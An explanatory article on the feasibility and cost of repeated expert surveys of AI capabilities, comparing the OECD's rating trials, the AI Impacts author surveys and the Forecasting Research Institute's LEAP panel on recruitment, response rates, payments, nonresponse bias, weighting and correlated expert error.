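# Repeated large-scale expert surveys of AI capabilities: feasibility and cost

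## Why researchers are surveyed about AI capabilities, and the three main programmes

An expert survey of AI capabilities collects judgements from researchers and other specialists about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a later date. It is a form of expert elicitation, which means gathering specialists' judgements by a set procedure, usually as numbers or probabilities. Governments use elicitation when they have to make a decision and the measurements they want are sparse or missing.

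Surveys of AI experts go back to at least 2009. AI changes so quickly that the results soon go out of date, so several organisations have tried to repeat their surveys. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA school tests, tried this and in 2023 doubted that it was feasible on a large scale. The Forecasting Research Institute has nevertheless surveyed a panel of several hundred experts roughly every month since June 2025.

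### What a survey adds to benchmark scores

Researchers also test AI systems directly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and thousands of these exist. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who wrote up the OECD's attempt in 2023, explain why benchmark scores did not serve the officials who plan education and employment policy. A typical benchmark covers one narrow task, and nobody had combined the results into broad abilities that these officials would recognise. Some skills that matter in people had no benchmark, and the scores did not always allow a comparison with human performance.

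The OECD used tests made for people to assess AI. In a 2016 pilot, its staff showed computer scientists questions from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers skills including literacy and numeracy, and asked whether AI could answer them. The experts imagined a development team with one year and one million dollars to adapt existing techniques to the questions, and judged whether that team would succeed. This method can cover abilities that no one has yet tested in AI, but it depends heavily on the experts' imagination.

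A benchmark score also doesn't show how much people will use the ability it measures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, which covers both scores and use. In 2025 its organisers asked panel members to predict scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics doctoral student several days, and the share of American work hours that would involve help from generative AI. The median expert expected that share to reach 18% by 2030, up from an estimated 4.1% in November 2024. It depends on what employers buy and what workers get used to, which a mathematics score doesn't measure.

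Tests of present AI systems cannot answer some questions about future events. In May and June 2026, LEAP's organisers asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) and 35% among members of the public.

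Surveying hundreds of people instead of a few trusted advisers reduces the effect of random errors in individual judgements, because the answers can be averaged. It also shows how far specialists disagree. When LEAP's organisers asked about sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, the top quarter of experts expected most of the revenue to come from drugs discovered with AI, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%. A minister with one adviser would hear only one of these views and might assume the whole field shared it.

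Expert judgement is most useful where nothing can be measured yet, so a survey may add little where good tests exist. The OECD's experts kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, which is one reason the OECD later used the benchmarks themselves.

### Rating the present and forecasting the future

The phrase "expert views on AI capabilities" often covers both ratings of present AI and forecasts. Forecasting is a different task because it requires experts to estimate how research, money and public decisions will develop over years. An expert can be good at rating present AI and poor at forecasting, or the reverse.

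Rating current AI capabilities mainly requires up-to-date technical knowledge. Baret and colleagues point out that information about these capabilities is scattered, changes quickly and comes in highly technical language. It also crosses specialisms. A test question with a diagram and text requires knowledge of both computer vision and language processing, and a language specialist who has missed recent work on vision may rate AI too low. The OECD treated agreement among raters as a sign of quality because the right answer should be knowable today. If two experts disagree about whether existing techniques can solve a problem, quite possibly one has read something the other has not.

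Forecasters need some of the same technical knowledge, especially over short periods. The experts in the 2016 pilot felt more confident about the next five years than about the next ten to twenty, because they could link the nearer date to research projects already under way. They were also used to making five-year projections, which grant applications typically require. Technical knowledge matters less for longer-range forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues treat the predictions as one piece of evidence among several, and concede that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape the field.

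This is why LEAP includes superforecasters, who need not be AI specialists. In the first three waves, their forecasts mostly matched the experts', though they predicted slightly less progress overall. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both groups could be wrong.

Disagreement also means something different in a forecast, because two well-informed people can read the same evidence and give different odds. Sharing references would therefore not remove all of the disagreement. LEAP's members often supply a range as well as a central estimate, which lets Murphy and colleagues separate the sources of variation in the answers. About 49% of the total variation comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty about their own estimates, and 51% from differences between forecasters.

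Rating current capabilities and forecasting future ones overlap slightly. In the OECD's pilot, experts imagined a team that had a year to work, so even a "current" rating included a small prediction about engineering. Grace and colleagues similarly called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year. But they asked *when* a task would become feasible, so the answers also depended on future discoveries. The OECD's later instructions excluded such discoveries by limiting experts to the application of existing techniques.

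### Waves, panels and repeated cross-sections

Suppose an organiser asks 100 researchers in January whether AI can reliably plan a business trip, and 40 say yes. In July, 100 researchers answer the same question and 55 say yes. Each round is called a wave. If the organiser invited a different 100 researchers in July, the survey is a repeated cross-section, and the rise of 15 could mean either that researchers changed their minds or that the July group was already more impressed by AI. If the same 100 answered both times, the survey is a panel. The organiser can then see how each person's answer changed, and might find that 20 people moved from no to yes while 5 moved the other way.

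In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. This thirteen-year shift was striking because the date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. The organisers had also widened the survey in 2023, from authors at two publication venues to authors at six. They found that respondents from the added venues held similar opinions, so a real change of mind is the more likely explanation. However, the two averages don't show which researchers changed their forecasts, or how many moved in the opposite direction.

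LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their forecasts. In its first wave, in summer 2025, members estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. They answered again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among individual participants, 15% raised their answer by more than a level, 11% lowered it by more than a level, and 74% stayed within one level. These rises and falls mostly cancel out in the average, so organisers can measure them only if the same busy people answer again.

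### The three programmes

The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project grew out of the 2016 pilot. Its staff asked computer scientists to rate AI against tests designed for people, and relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts for the pilot and its 2021 follow-up. In 2022 they extended the method to PISA questions and occupational tasks. That year they also ran a larger trial with the PISA science test and approached about 170 experienced specialists, as well as graduate students. The questionnaire was completed by 18 specialists and 15 students, some of whom were paid.

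Katja Grace and colleagues, several of them at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They survey people who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences. The first edition ran in 2016. The 2022 edition had 738 respondents and the October 2023 edition had 2,778, making it, to its organisers' knowledge, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Zhang and colleagues ran a closely related survey in 2019 and adapted many of the 2016 questions. The series is mainly a repeated cross-section, although researchers have matched some respondents to their 2016 answers.

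LEAP, the newest of the three, has been a panel from the start. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it with academics from several universities, including Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. The organisers look for people policymakers would be likely to consult: computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The panel had 339 experts in its first three waves, which began in June 2025, but not everyone answers every wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summary covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The tenth wave closed on 7 July 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The organisers intend to continue for at least three years from the launch.

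### The OECD's verdict

After the 2022 trial, Baret and colleagues concluded that repeating a large survey of expert judgement on AI capabilities would be "highly challenging, if feasible at all". The project had hoped to update its measures every two to five years, but even that seemed unachievable with a large number of experts.

LEAP's ten waves do not simply refute this, because the OECD wanted people with detailed technical knowledge to rate current AI on long tests, question by question. LEAP's members mostly make forecasts, and they can include economists and policy researchers. The OECD faced a combination of three shortages, which affect the two designs to different degrees.

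The two-day meeting in 2016 involved travel and accommodation costs for every expert. The online trial in 2022 avoided those costs, but payment proved to be the most important incentive, and the total paid rises with each additional expert and survey wave. Recruiting experts also took the project team far more time than the OECD had expected.

The experts' time was even scarcer. The adult-skills test alone had 113 questions, and experts had to judge each one separately. Specialists who withdrew from the 2022 trial typically cited a lack of time or interest. Even in the committed core group, whose members discussed their ratings in three-hour online meetings, nobody went back to the questionnaire afterwards to revise their answers.

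Finally, few people were qualified to answer the questions. Many questions required knowledge of several branches of AI, so the team could not send the picture questions to one set of specialists and the text questions to another. An open call for volunteers would not have guaranteed the necessary expertise. Industry researchers, who might have known the most about the newest systems, were often uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy.

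These shortages make each other worse. Organisers can save experts' time by giving each one only a fraction of the questions, but then they need more experts. Grace and colleagues had enough respondents to do this in 2023. They gave each one 4 of their 39 AI tasks and still collected around 250 estimates per task. With the OECD's 33 respondents, the same division would have left three or four answers per question.

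## Finding qualified researchers and getting them to take part

There is no register of AI experts, so anyone who wants to survey them must first build a sampling frame, the list from which they choose people to invite. Organisers decide who counts as an expert when they build this list. Most of the people on it will decline or never reply. Organisers who want new respondents for every wave must repeat all of this work each time, while those who run a panel do most of it at the start.

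### Building the list

The simplest rule is to invite everyone who recently published at a leading AI venue. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers at five conferences and one journal. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Another team could rebuild this list from public records without having to judge who is expert enough. Each year's conferences also bring new authors, which suits a survey that needs fresh respondents. However, under this rule a student with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. The rule also leaves out engineers whose employers don't publish their work, and economists and policy researchers who publish elsewhere.

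Even a long list of researchers can be too short when several survey teams want to use it. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), the organisers randomly divided the authors from two conferences with another survey team and wrote to about 4,271 of them.

Survey organisers can use citation counts to find the researchers whose work others use most. LEAP's organisers, Murphy and colleagues, searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for the 200 researchers most cited for AI papers published since 2012. Citations build up over years, so people with long careers tend to rank highest. The organisers therefore added 100 early- and mid-career researchers, ranked by citations per year since publication, and the lead author of each of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences. The search topics also included earthquake warning systems and mineral prospecting,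 so a highly cited researcher may know little about the newest language models.

People who build commercial AI models may appear on neither list. To reach them, LEAP's organisers looked for the named core contributors to recent models from 20 leading laboratories, and found 209 of the 220 people they wanted. They also hoped to invite 550 technical staff from other well-funded AI companies but could identify only 370, and their source had no contact details for 10 of the top 30 companies. This approach depends on what companies make public, so the most secretive ones are the hardest to cover.

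LEAP's other two groups are economists and policy researchers. The organisers invited highly cited economists, members of an existing panel of prominent economists, and people who had attended events on the economics of AI. They picked the policy researchers at random from the research staff of 62 think tanks and think-tank programmes.

Referrals can turn up qualified people who are missing from every public list. The OECD approached 170 experienced researchers in 2022, and its core group had recommended 119 of them. Its staff found the other 51 on the webpages of laboratories and other organisations and in lists of conference attendees. Choosing people by hand also let the OECD aim for variety. Its list covered 19 countries, and about a third of the people on it (59) were women, compared with about a tenth of the conference authors in 2023.

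People asked for referrals may recommend colleagues who think as they do. LEAP's organisers tried to counter this by asking each invited expert to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This led to 172 more invitations. To join, a referred person had to meet the criteria for another part of the sampling frame or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). Only seven of those who enrolled did not meet this requirement.

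### Questions that cross specialisms

A long list of potential participants is of little use if few of them can answer the questions. The OECD had this problem with questions that combined pictures and text.

Each added specialism that a question requires reduces the number of researchers qualified to answer it. Suppose that, on a list of 200 researchers, 80 closely follow new work on vision and 80 closely follow new work on language. If the two interests are unrelated, only about 32 people follow both. If the question also requires knowledge of automated reasoning, which 40% of the list follows, about 13 remain. Real interests overlap, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

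The OECD could not sort its mixed questions by specialism, and splitting each one would not have helped. A vision specialist could say whether AI can read the graph, and a language specialist whether it can follow the paragraph. But AI could do both and still fail the question, because it also has to connect what it found in the graph with what it read. The experts in the OECD's 2016 pilot agreed that AI systems of the time were commonly weak on such questions. The OECD's later instructions asked experts to imagine one integrated system that would answer all the questions, so a specialist who judged only one component would not have told the OECD what it wanted to know.

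Tests based on occupations require even broader knowledge from the experts. Some of the tasks required knowledge of robotics, and Baret and colleagues also needed organisational and industrial psychologists to explain what a task involves for a human worker.

LEAP's organisers reduce the problem by giving respondents background information and past figures with each question. This works reasonably well for forecasting a benchmark score, since an economist can extend the trend from earlier scores. It would be much harder to brief a non-specialist well enough to judge whether existing techniques could solve an unfamiliar science question. The number of qualified people therefore depends on the type of question as well as the size of the field.

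### The OECD's recruitment trial

In 2022 OECD staff set out to learn how many experts they could find in a limited time, how many would respond, and whether these people needed an incentive. The first e-mail briefly introduced the project, named any colleague who had recommended the recipient, and asked whether the recipient would like to know more. Only those who showed interest received a second e-mail with details of the survey and any reward. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. It relies on people being more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one.

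| Group | Approached | Answered the first contact | Finished the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced researchers recommended by the core group | 119 | 34 | 13 |
| Experienced researchers found by OECD staff | 51 | 10 | 5 |
| Graduate students | unknown | 19 | 15 |
| Total | unknown | 63 | 33 |

Baret and colleagues give a final response rate of 52%, but this is the share who finished among people who had already replied. Of the 170 experienced researchers approached, 18 (about 11%) finished. A similar figure for the students can't be calculated because they joined through a form sent to university forums and the core experts, and nobody counted how many students saw it. The students supplied nearly half of the finished questionnaires, and without them the trial would have had very little data.

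Referrals clearly helped Baret and colleagues find experienced researchers, but there is little sign that they persuaded anyone to complete the survey. Recommended researchers replied more often than others (29% against 20%), but the shares who went on to finish were almost equal (11% and 10%), and the team's own statistical tests found no significant difference. Baret and colleagues stress the importance of referrals, noting that 77% of the experienced researchers who replied had been recommended. However, 70% of those approached had also been recommended, so the figure is not far from what one would expect if a recommendation made no difference.

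The 44 experienced researchers who replied then became the subjects of a small experiment. The team divided them at random into four groups of 11:

- The first group would receive an honorarium (a fixed payment for taking part) of EUR 800.
- The second would be co-authors of a future report.
- The third would receive both the money and the co-authorship.
- The fourth would receive nothing.

All the students would receive EUR 250. Among the experienced researchers, the completion rate was highest for those offered both money and co-authorship. More than half of those offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. The rate was also low for those offered nothing.

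With 11 people in each group, one person's decision changes a completion rate by nine percentage points. "More than half" of 11 means at least six people, and "fewer than one in five" means at most two. If eight of these 22 researchers were going to finish whichever reward they were offered, chance alone would split them six to two, or more unevenly, almost one time in five. The evidence that paying people helps is stronger when the groups are combined. The published results imply that at least 13 of the 22 researchers offered an honorarium finished, compared with at most 5 of the 22 who were not offered one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about 3% of the time.

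The experiment also doesn't show whether money would have persuaded more people to reply. Only the second e-mail mentioned the rewards, so the 126 researchers who didn't answer the first one never learned that they might have earned EUR 800. Mentioning the payment in the first e-mail might bring more replies in a repeat of the trial.

Respondents said their strongest motive was interest in the assessment and its questions, and their weakest was co-authorship. These answers come only from people who finished, and some may have preferred to mention curiosity rather than money. Many of those who gave up also seem to have been interested in the subject, since fifteen of them still wanted to meet the team and hear about the project. The length of the questionnaire probably put them off more than the topic did.

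### Response rates in other surveys

Surveys of conference authors have recruited participants somewhat more successfully than the OECD, with much shorter questionnaires. About 20% of those invited responded in 2016. For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports 524 responses from 2,652 authors (also 20%). However, respondents could skip questions, and only 296 (11% of those contacted) gave usable forecasts. The researchers also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 (24%) replied, so people who had taken part before were only slightly more willing than people contacted for the first time.

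The response rate fell to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but these figures include people who answered only part of the survey. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished, compared with 95% in 2023. The share of invited authors who finished therefore rose slightly, from about 13% to about 14%, even though the organisers sent more than four times as many invitations in 2023. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of only around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

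A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, according to an *FAQ* in which AI Impacts defends the methods of its own competing survey. AI Impacts describes the 2025 survey as 53% larger than its own, which would mean roughly 4,250 respondents and something like 100,000 invitations. Even with thousands of answers, such a survey can leave readers unsure whether the 96% who didn't respond would have agreed with those who did.

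The response rate from asking people in person looks high partly because it leaves out those who refused on the spot. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes approaching randomly chosen attendees at AI conferences in Stockholm and Prague in 2018. The team collected 406 e-mail addresses, sent each person a link and up to two reminders, and received 164 complete responses, a rate of 40%. Everyone who gave an address had already agreed to take part, so the fairest comparison is with the OECD researchers who had answered the first e-mail, of whom 41% finished.

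Conference attendance is also only a rough sign of expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discarded seven responses from people in jobs such as sales, human resources and journalism. The choice of conference also affected the results. Attendees at the Prague conference on human-level AI expected the technology sooner and with less uncertainty than those at the two general conferences in Stockholm.

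LEAP's organisers started with a frame of 1,773 people and had to expand it to 4,013 to get enough respondents. By the end of the third wave, 280 of the 4,013 (7%) had completed at least one survey. Most of the panel's other 59 experts presumably came from the 172 referrals. If so, about a third of the referred experts took part, a far higher share than in the main frame.

| Survey | People approached | People who took part | Share |
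|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees, in person, 2018 | 406 who gave an address | 164 finished | 40% |
| Conference authors, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 answered at least partly | 20% |
| Conference authors, 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 answered at least partly | 17% |
| Authors at six venues, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 answered at least partly | 15% |
| OECD trial, experienced researchers, 2022 | 170 | 18 finished | 11% |
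| LEAP, first three waves, 2025 | 4,013 | 280 finished at least one wave | 7% |

These projects asked for very different amounts of effort. The 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, while LEAP asked participants for 30 to 40 minutes every month, and the OECD asked for detailed ratings of a long test. The difference in effort makes response rates a poor measure of how well LEAP and the 2023 survey recruited.

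### Payments and reminders

The best evidence on payment comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed conference authors. Before the main launch, the organisers offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers decided to pay everyone. These groups were about ninety times as large as the OECD's, and the authors who were offered money knew about it when they decided whether to respond.

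Paying respondents around the world is awkward. Respondents in 2023 could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, but in some countries the payment service allowed only donations. Researchers in those countries had less reason to respond, which could make the sample less balanced.

LEAP's experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 for each of 12 surveys. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. Murphy and colleagues also award prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued explanations, because a flat fee rewards people for finishing but gives them no reason to think hard. Few experts seem to have abused the flat fee, since after three waves the organisers had excluded two for rushing through the surveys with almost no explanation.

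Reminders cost much less than payments. In 2022, 8–9% of the invited authors took part at first, and about 17% had taken part after several reminders. AI Impacts also tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including Oxford University's, and saw no systematic effect, but this was not a careful experiment because the organisers kept changing other parts of the message.

### Who stays away

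A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. If the 15% who answer hold the same mix of views as the 85% who don't, the average will be about right. When the two groups' views differ, the survey has nonresponse bias.

To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invited author, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Respondents were more likely to work in universities and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work.

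Some of these gaps matter more than others. In 2023, respondents' citation counts had no significant effect on when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. The shortage of prominent researchers may therefore have done little harm to that forecast. But respondents with a first degree from Asia expected this about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a sample with more of them would have given an earlier date.

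Researchers who worry about AI risk might also be especially keen to answer a survey that asks about it. AI Impacts therefore told recipients only that its survey concerned "the future of AI progress". It also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. This is good evidence that the estimate was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of bias.

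It is hard to learn why people decline, because most of them don't explain. In the 2024 edition of the survey, the organisers added a link where people could give their reasons, but only 12 out of tens of thousands did so. Two of the 12 objected to the likely consequences of this kind of research, such as shifting attention from present problems to long-term risks.

LEAP's first wave had two large imbalances between the people invited and those who responded. Staff of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. The organisers defined these ties broadly, including anyone whose work focused on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. Other differences were smaller. For example, 56% of those invited had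 more than ten years' experience, compared with 50% of respondents.

### What reweighting can repair

Organisers can correct a known imbalance by weighting each group's answers by the group's share of the people invited divided by its share of the respondents. In LEAP, people tied to effective altruism were 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents, so each of their answers would count as half an answer. People from top laboratories were 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents, so each of their answers would count as 2.25 answers.

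These simple weights apply when only one characteristic is out of balance. Murphy and colleagues had to balance several at once, including age, experience, gender, education and continent, so they used raking, a standard method in opinion polling. The analyst adjusts the weights until the sample matches the target on one characteristic, then does the same for the next, which slightly worsens the match on the first, and repeats the cycle until the weights barely change. In LEAP's first wave, raking reduced the share of respondents tied to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised top laboratories' share from 8% to 16%.

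The weighting barely changed LEAP's main results, and some arithmetic helps to explain why. The error caused by having too many people from one group is

(share of respondents − share of people invited) × (difference in opinion between that group and everyone else).

Suppose that 60% of the people tied to effective altruism expect some event, compared with 40% of the others. With the group at 28% of respondents instead of its proper 14%, the overall result rises by 0.14 × 20, or about 3 percentage points. Even a group with twice its proper share will have a limited effect on the result unless its opinions are very different from everyone else's.

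Weighting cannot repair a difference that nobody recorded. People who take part may be more curious about forecasting than those who refuse, or less busy, or more confident that AI matters. The resulting error is

(share of invited people who did not respond) × (difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents).

If the same 20-point difference separated respondents from non-respondents in a survey with a 15% response rate, the error would be 0.85 × 20, or 17 points. Nobody has shown that the real difference is anywhere near that large. But weighting cannot reveal its size, because it assumes, for example, that the 30-year-old male academics who answered think like those who did not.

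An experiment could test this assumption. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. If the extra money brought in many reluctant people and the answers stayed the same, the organisers could trust the cheaper sample more. If the answers changed, the difference would be a rough measure of the bias. Doing this once would probably be worth the money for a survey that runs for years.

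Weighting also cannot add people who were never on the list. LEAP's weighting targets come from the organisers' initial list, so they also leave out anyone missing from it, such as an engineer whose employer keeps staff names private. The organisers chose to give computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers a quarter of the total weight each, although 36% of the people invited came from industry. Equal weights are reasonable if the aim is to compare the four groups, but another team could defend different proportions and publish slightly different "expert" forecasts from the same answers.

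### Company secrecy

Business secrecy had made industry researchers wary of the OECD's trial, and they were also the hardest group for LEAP's organisers to recruit. Of the 1,640 people invited from industry, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists, and 11% for policy researchers.

More money may help with part of this problem. Baret and colleagues suggest that industry researchers might need a larger payment, and EUR 800 may mean little to someone on a technology company's salary. But employees would still be bound by their confidentiality agreements. Anonymous answers protect them from embarrassment but may still reveal confidential information. An employee who has seen an unreleased model solve a task cannot easily give an honest forecast about that task without drawing on what they saw.

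Some LEAP members deal with this by declining to answer questions on which they have inside information. The organisers allow this, and to avoid mistaking these members' quick surveys for carelessness, they excluded respondents only if their surveys were unusually fast and their written explanations were also very short. This solution is honest, but it removes the answers of the people who know most about those questions.

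It is hard to tell how much this distorts the results. In 2025 the leaders of the top laboratories predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of LEAP's experts expected slower progress. If laboratory staff had good private reasons to agree with their leaders, a panel with too few of them would underestimate the pace of progress. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of industry staff and those of the other groups, and these were rarely statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only the industry staff who felt free to take part. Weighting assumes that respondents from top laboratories represent the colleagues who declined, but those colleagues may have declined because of what they knew.

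## How many experts are needed

The OECD had 12 experts rate AI and then 33, while Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778. The number needed depends on what the organiser wants to learn. Measuring accurately what the field believes about AI can take hundreds of people. If the aim is to find out what is true about AI, most of the benefit comes from the first dozen, because experts tend to make some of the same mistakes.

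### Measuring what the field believes

Suppose an organiser picks n experts at random from a large field and averages their answers. The result will differ somewhat from the average of the whole field, because a different draw would have picked different people. The typical size of this difference is the standard error:

σ/√n

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many experts.

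On LEAP's question about sales of AI-discovered drugs, at least 40 percentage points separated the top quarter of experts from the bottom quarter. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 30 points. The standard error of the average would then be 8.7 points with 12 experts, 3 points with 100, and 1.6 points with LEAP's full panel of 339. A sample average usually falls within two standard errors of the true average, so the average of 12 experts could easily be off by 17 points, and the full panel's by about 3.

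Comparing groups of experts takes more people. If LEAP's four professional groups were equal in size, each would have about 85 members, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of 4.6 points on this question. Only gaps of about 9 points or more would be statistically significant, which may partly explain why Murphy and colleagues rarely found significant differences between the groups. They also report medians for most questions. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers than the mean, but with bell-shaped data it needs about 57% more respondents for the same precision.

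A small field makes recruitment harder, but a sample of a given size gives a more precise estimate because it covers more of the field. If only 200 people in the world are qualified and 100 of them answer, the standard error is about 30% smaller than the usual formula gives.

The formula assumes a random sample, so it leaves out nonresponse bias, which doesn't shrink as more people take part. With thousands of respondents, this bias is probably a much bigger problem than the standard error.

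### Errors that experts share

Averaging experts' answers cannot remove errors they all share, which matters to an organiser who wants to know what is true about AI. Experts read many of the same papers and try the same systems, so they may all be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Let σ now stand for the typical error of a single expert, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the average, which is its typical error squared, is

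σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

This can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) includes a similar calculation for equally skilled experts, in which adding experts reduces only the individual part of the error.

The table shows results for a modest correlation of 0.2. The last column gives the number of experts with unrelated errors who would be equally accurate.

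| Experts | Typical error if errors are unrelated | Typical error if ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 0.60σ | 2.8 |
| 12 | 0.29σ | 0.52σ | 3.8 |
| 33 | 0.17σ | 0.47σ | 4.5 |
| 339 | 0.05σ | 0.45σ | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.45σ | 5.0 |

Going from 12 experts to 1,000 reduces the error only from about 0.52σ to 0.45σ. However many experts are surveyed, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, which is 5 in this case. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". More recently, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of language models as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so nine models were worth only 2.18 independent ones, and the first five provided 90% of that.

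The 0.2 figure is only an illustration, and the correlation among AI experts probably varies from question to question. Experts don't all make the same errors. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI.

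The spread of experts' answers to a question reflects only the individual part of their error, (1 − ρ)σ², so it doesn't reveal how large the shared part is. If every expert is 20 points too pessimistic, the spread is the same as it would be without that bias. A survey's standard error can therefore be tiny even when the average answer is far from the truth, and nobody can tell until the outcome is known.

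This appears to have happened with AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI did reach that level by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Recruiting more people with the same outlook would not have corrected these errors. Combining forecasts still helped with individual errors, since across all subjects the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

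*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found a similar pattern in professional forecasts of the economy, where the average forecast beat most of the individual forecasters less than 70% of the time. In simulated crowds whose members had no bias, the average beat most individuals almost every time.

Organisers can reduce shared error by recruiting people whose mistakes are likely to differ. Suppose the correlation between experts' errors is 0.2 within each of four professions but zero between them. The average forecast of three experts from each profession would have a typical error of 0.34σ, which is lower than that of 1,000 experts from a single profession. Real professions are unlikely to be this independent, and the similar forecasts of LEAP's four groups are consistent with some shared error. Even so, adding an expert with a different background usually reduces error more than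 adding another with the same background.

### Testing the OECD's conclusion

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) concludes from its 2022 trial that "more experts do not add value to the results". Twelve experts from the core group and the 33 researchers and students who had completed the recruitment trial rated how confident they were that AI could answer each of 20 PISA science questions.

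| Questions | Average confidence, 12 core experts | Average confidence, 33 new experts | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% | 5 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 62% | 53% | 9 | 1.7 |
| Hard | 56% | 45% | 11 | 2.0 |

The last column is a rough check based on the OECD's published figures. In its literacy and science assessments, the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was between 14.5 and 17.3 points, or about 16. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

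√(16²/12 + 16²/33) ≈ 5.4 points

The 11-point gap on hard questions is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time, so the two groups may really have held different views.

This check is only approximate, for several reasons:

- The 16-point spread describes each expert's average over a whole test. Averages over the hard questions alone probably vary more, which would make the gap less impressive.
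- The new experts could choose any value from 0% to 100%, while earlier core-group assessments had used steps of 25 points. Some of the gap may come from the scale.
- The core experts had received the questions in advance and had worked together on an earlier assessment, so their answers may not have been independent.
- Neither group was a random sample, and nearly half of the new experts were students.

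The trial was also too small to show that the two groups agreed. With a standard error of 5.4 points, a true gap would have to be about 15 points to have an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant. The OECD noted that ratings varied about as much among the new experts as in the core group. Adding experts doesn't reduce this variation, but it does make the average more precise, lowering its standard error from 4.6 points with 12 experts to 2.8 with 33.

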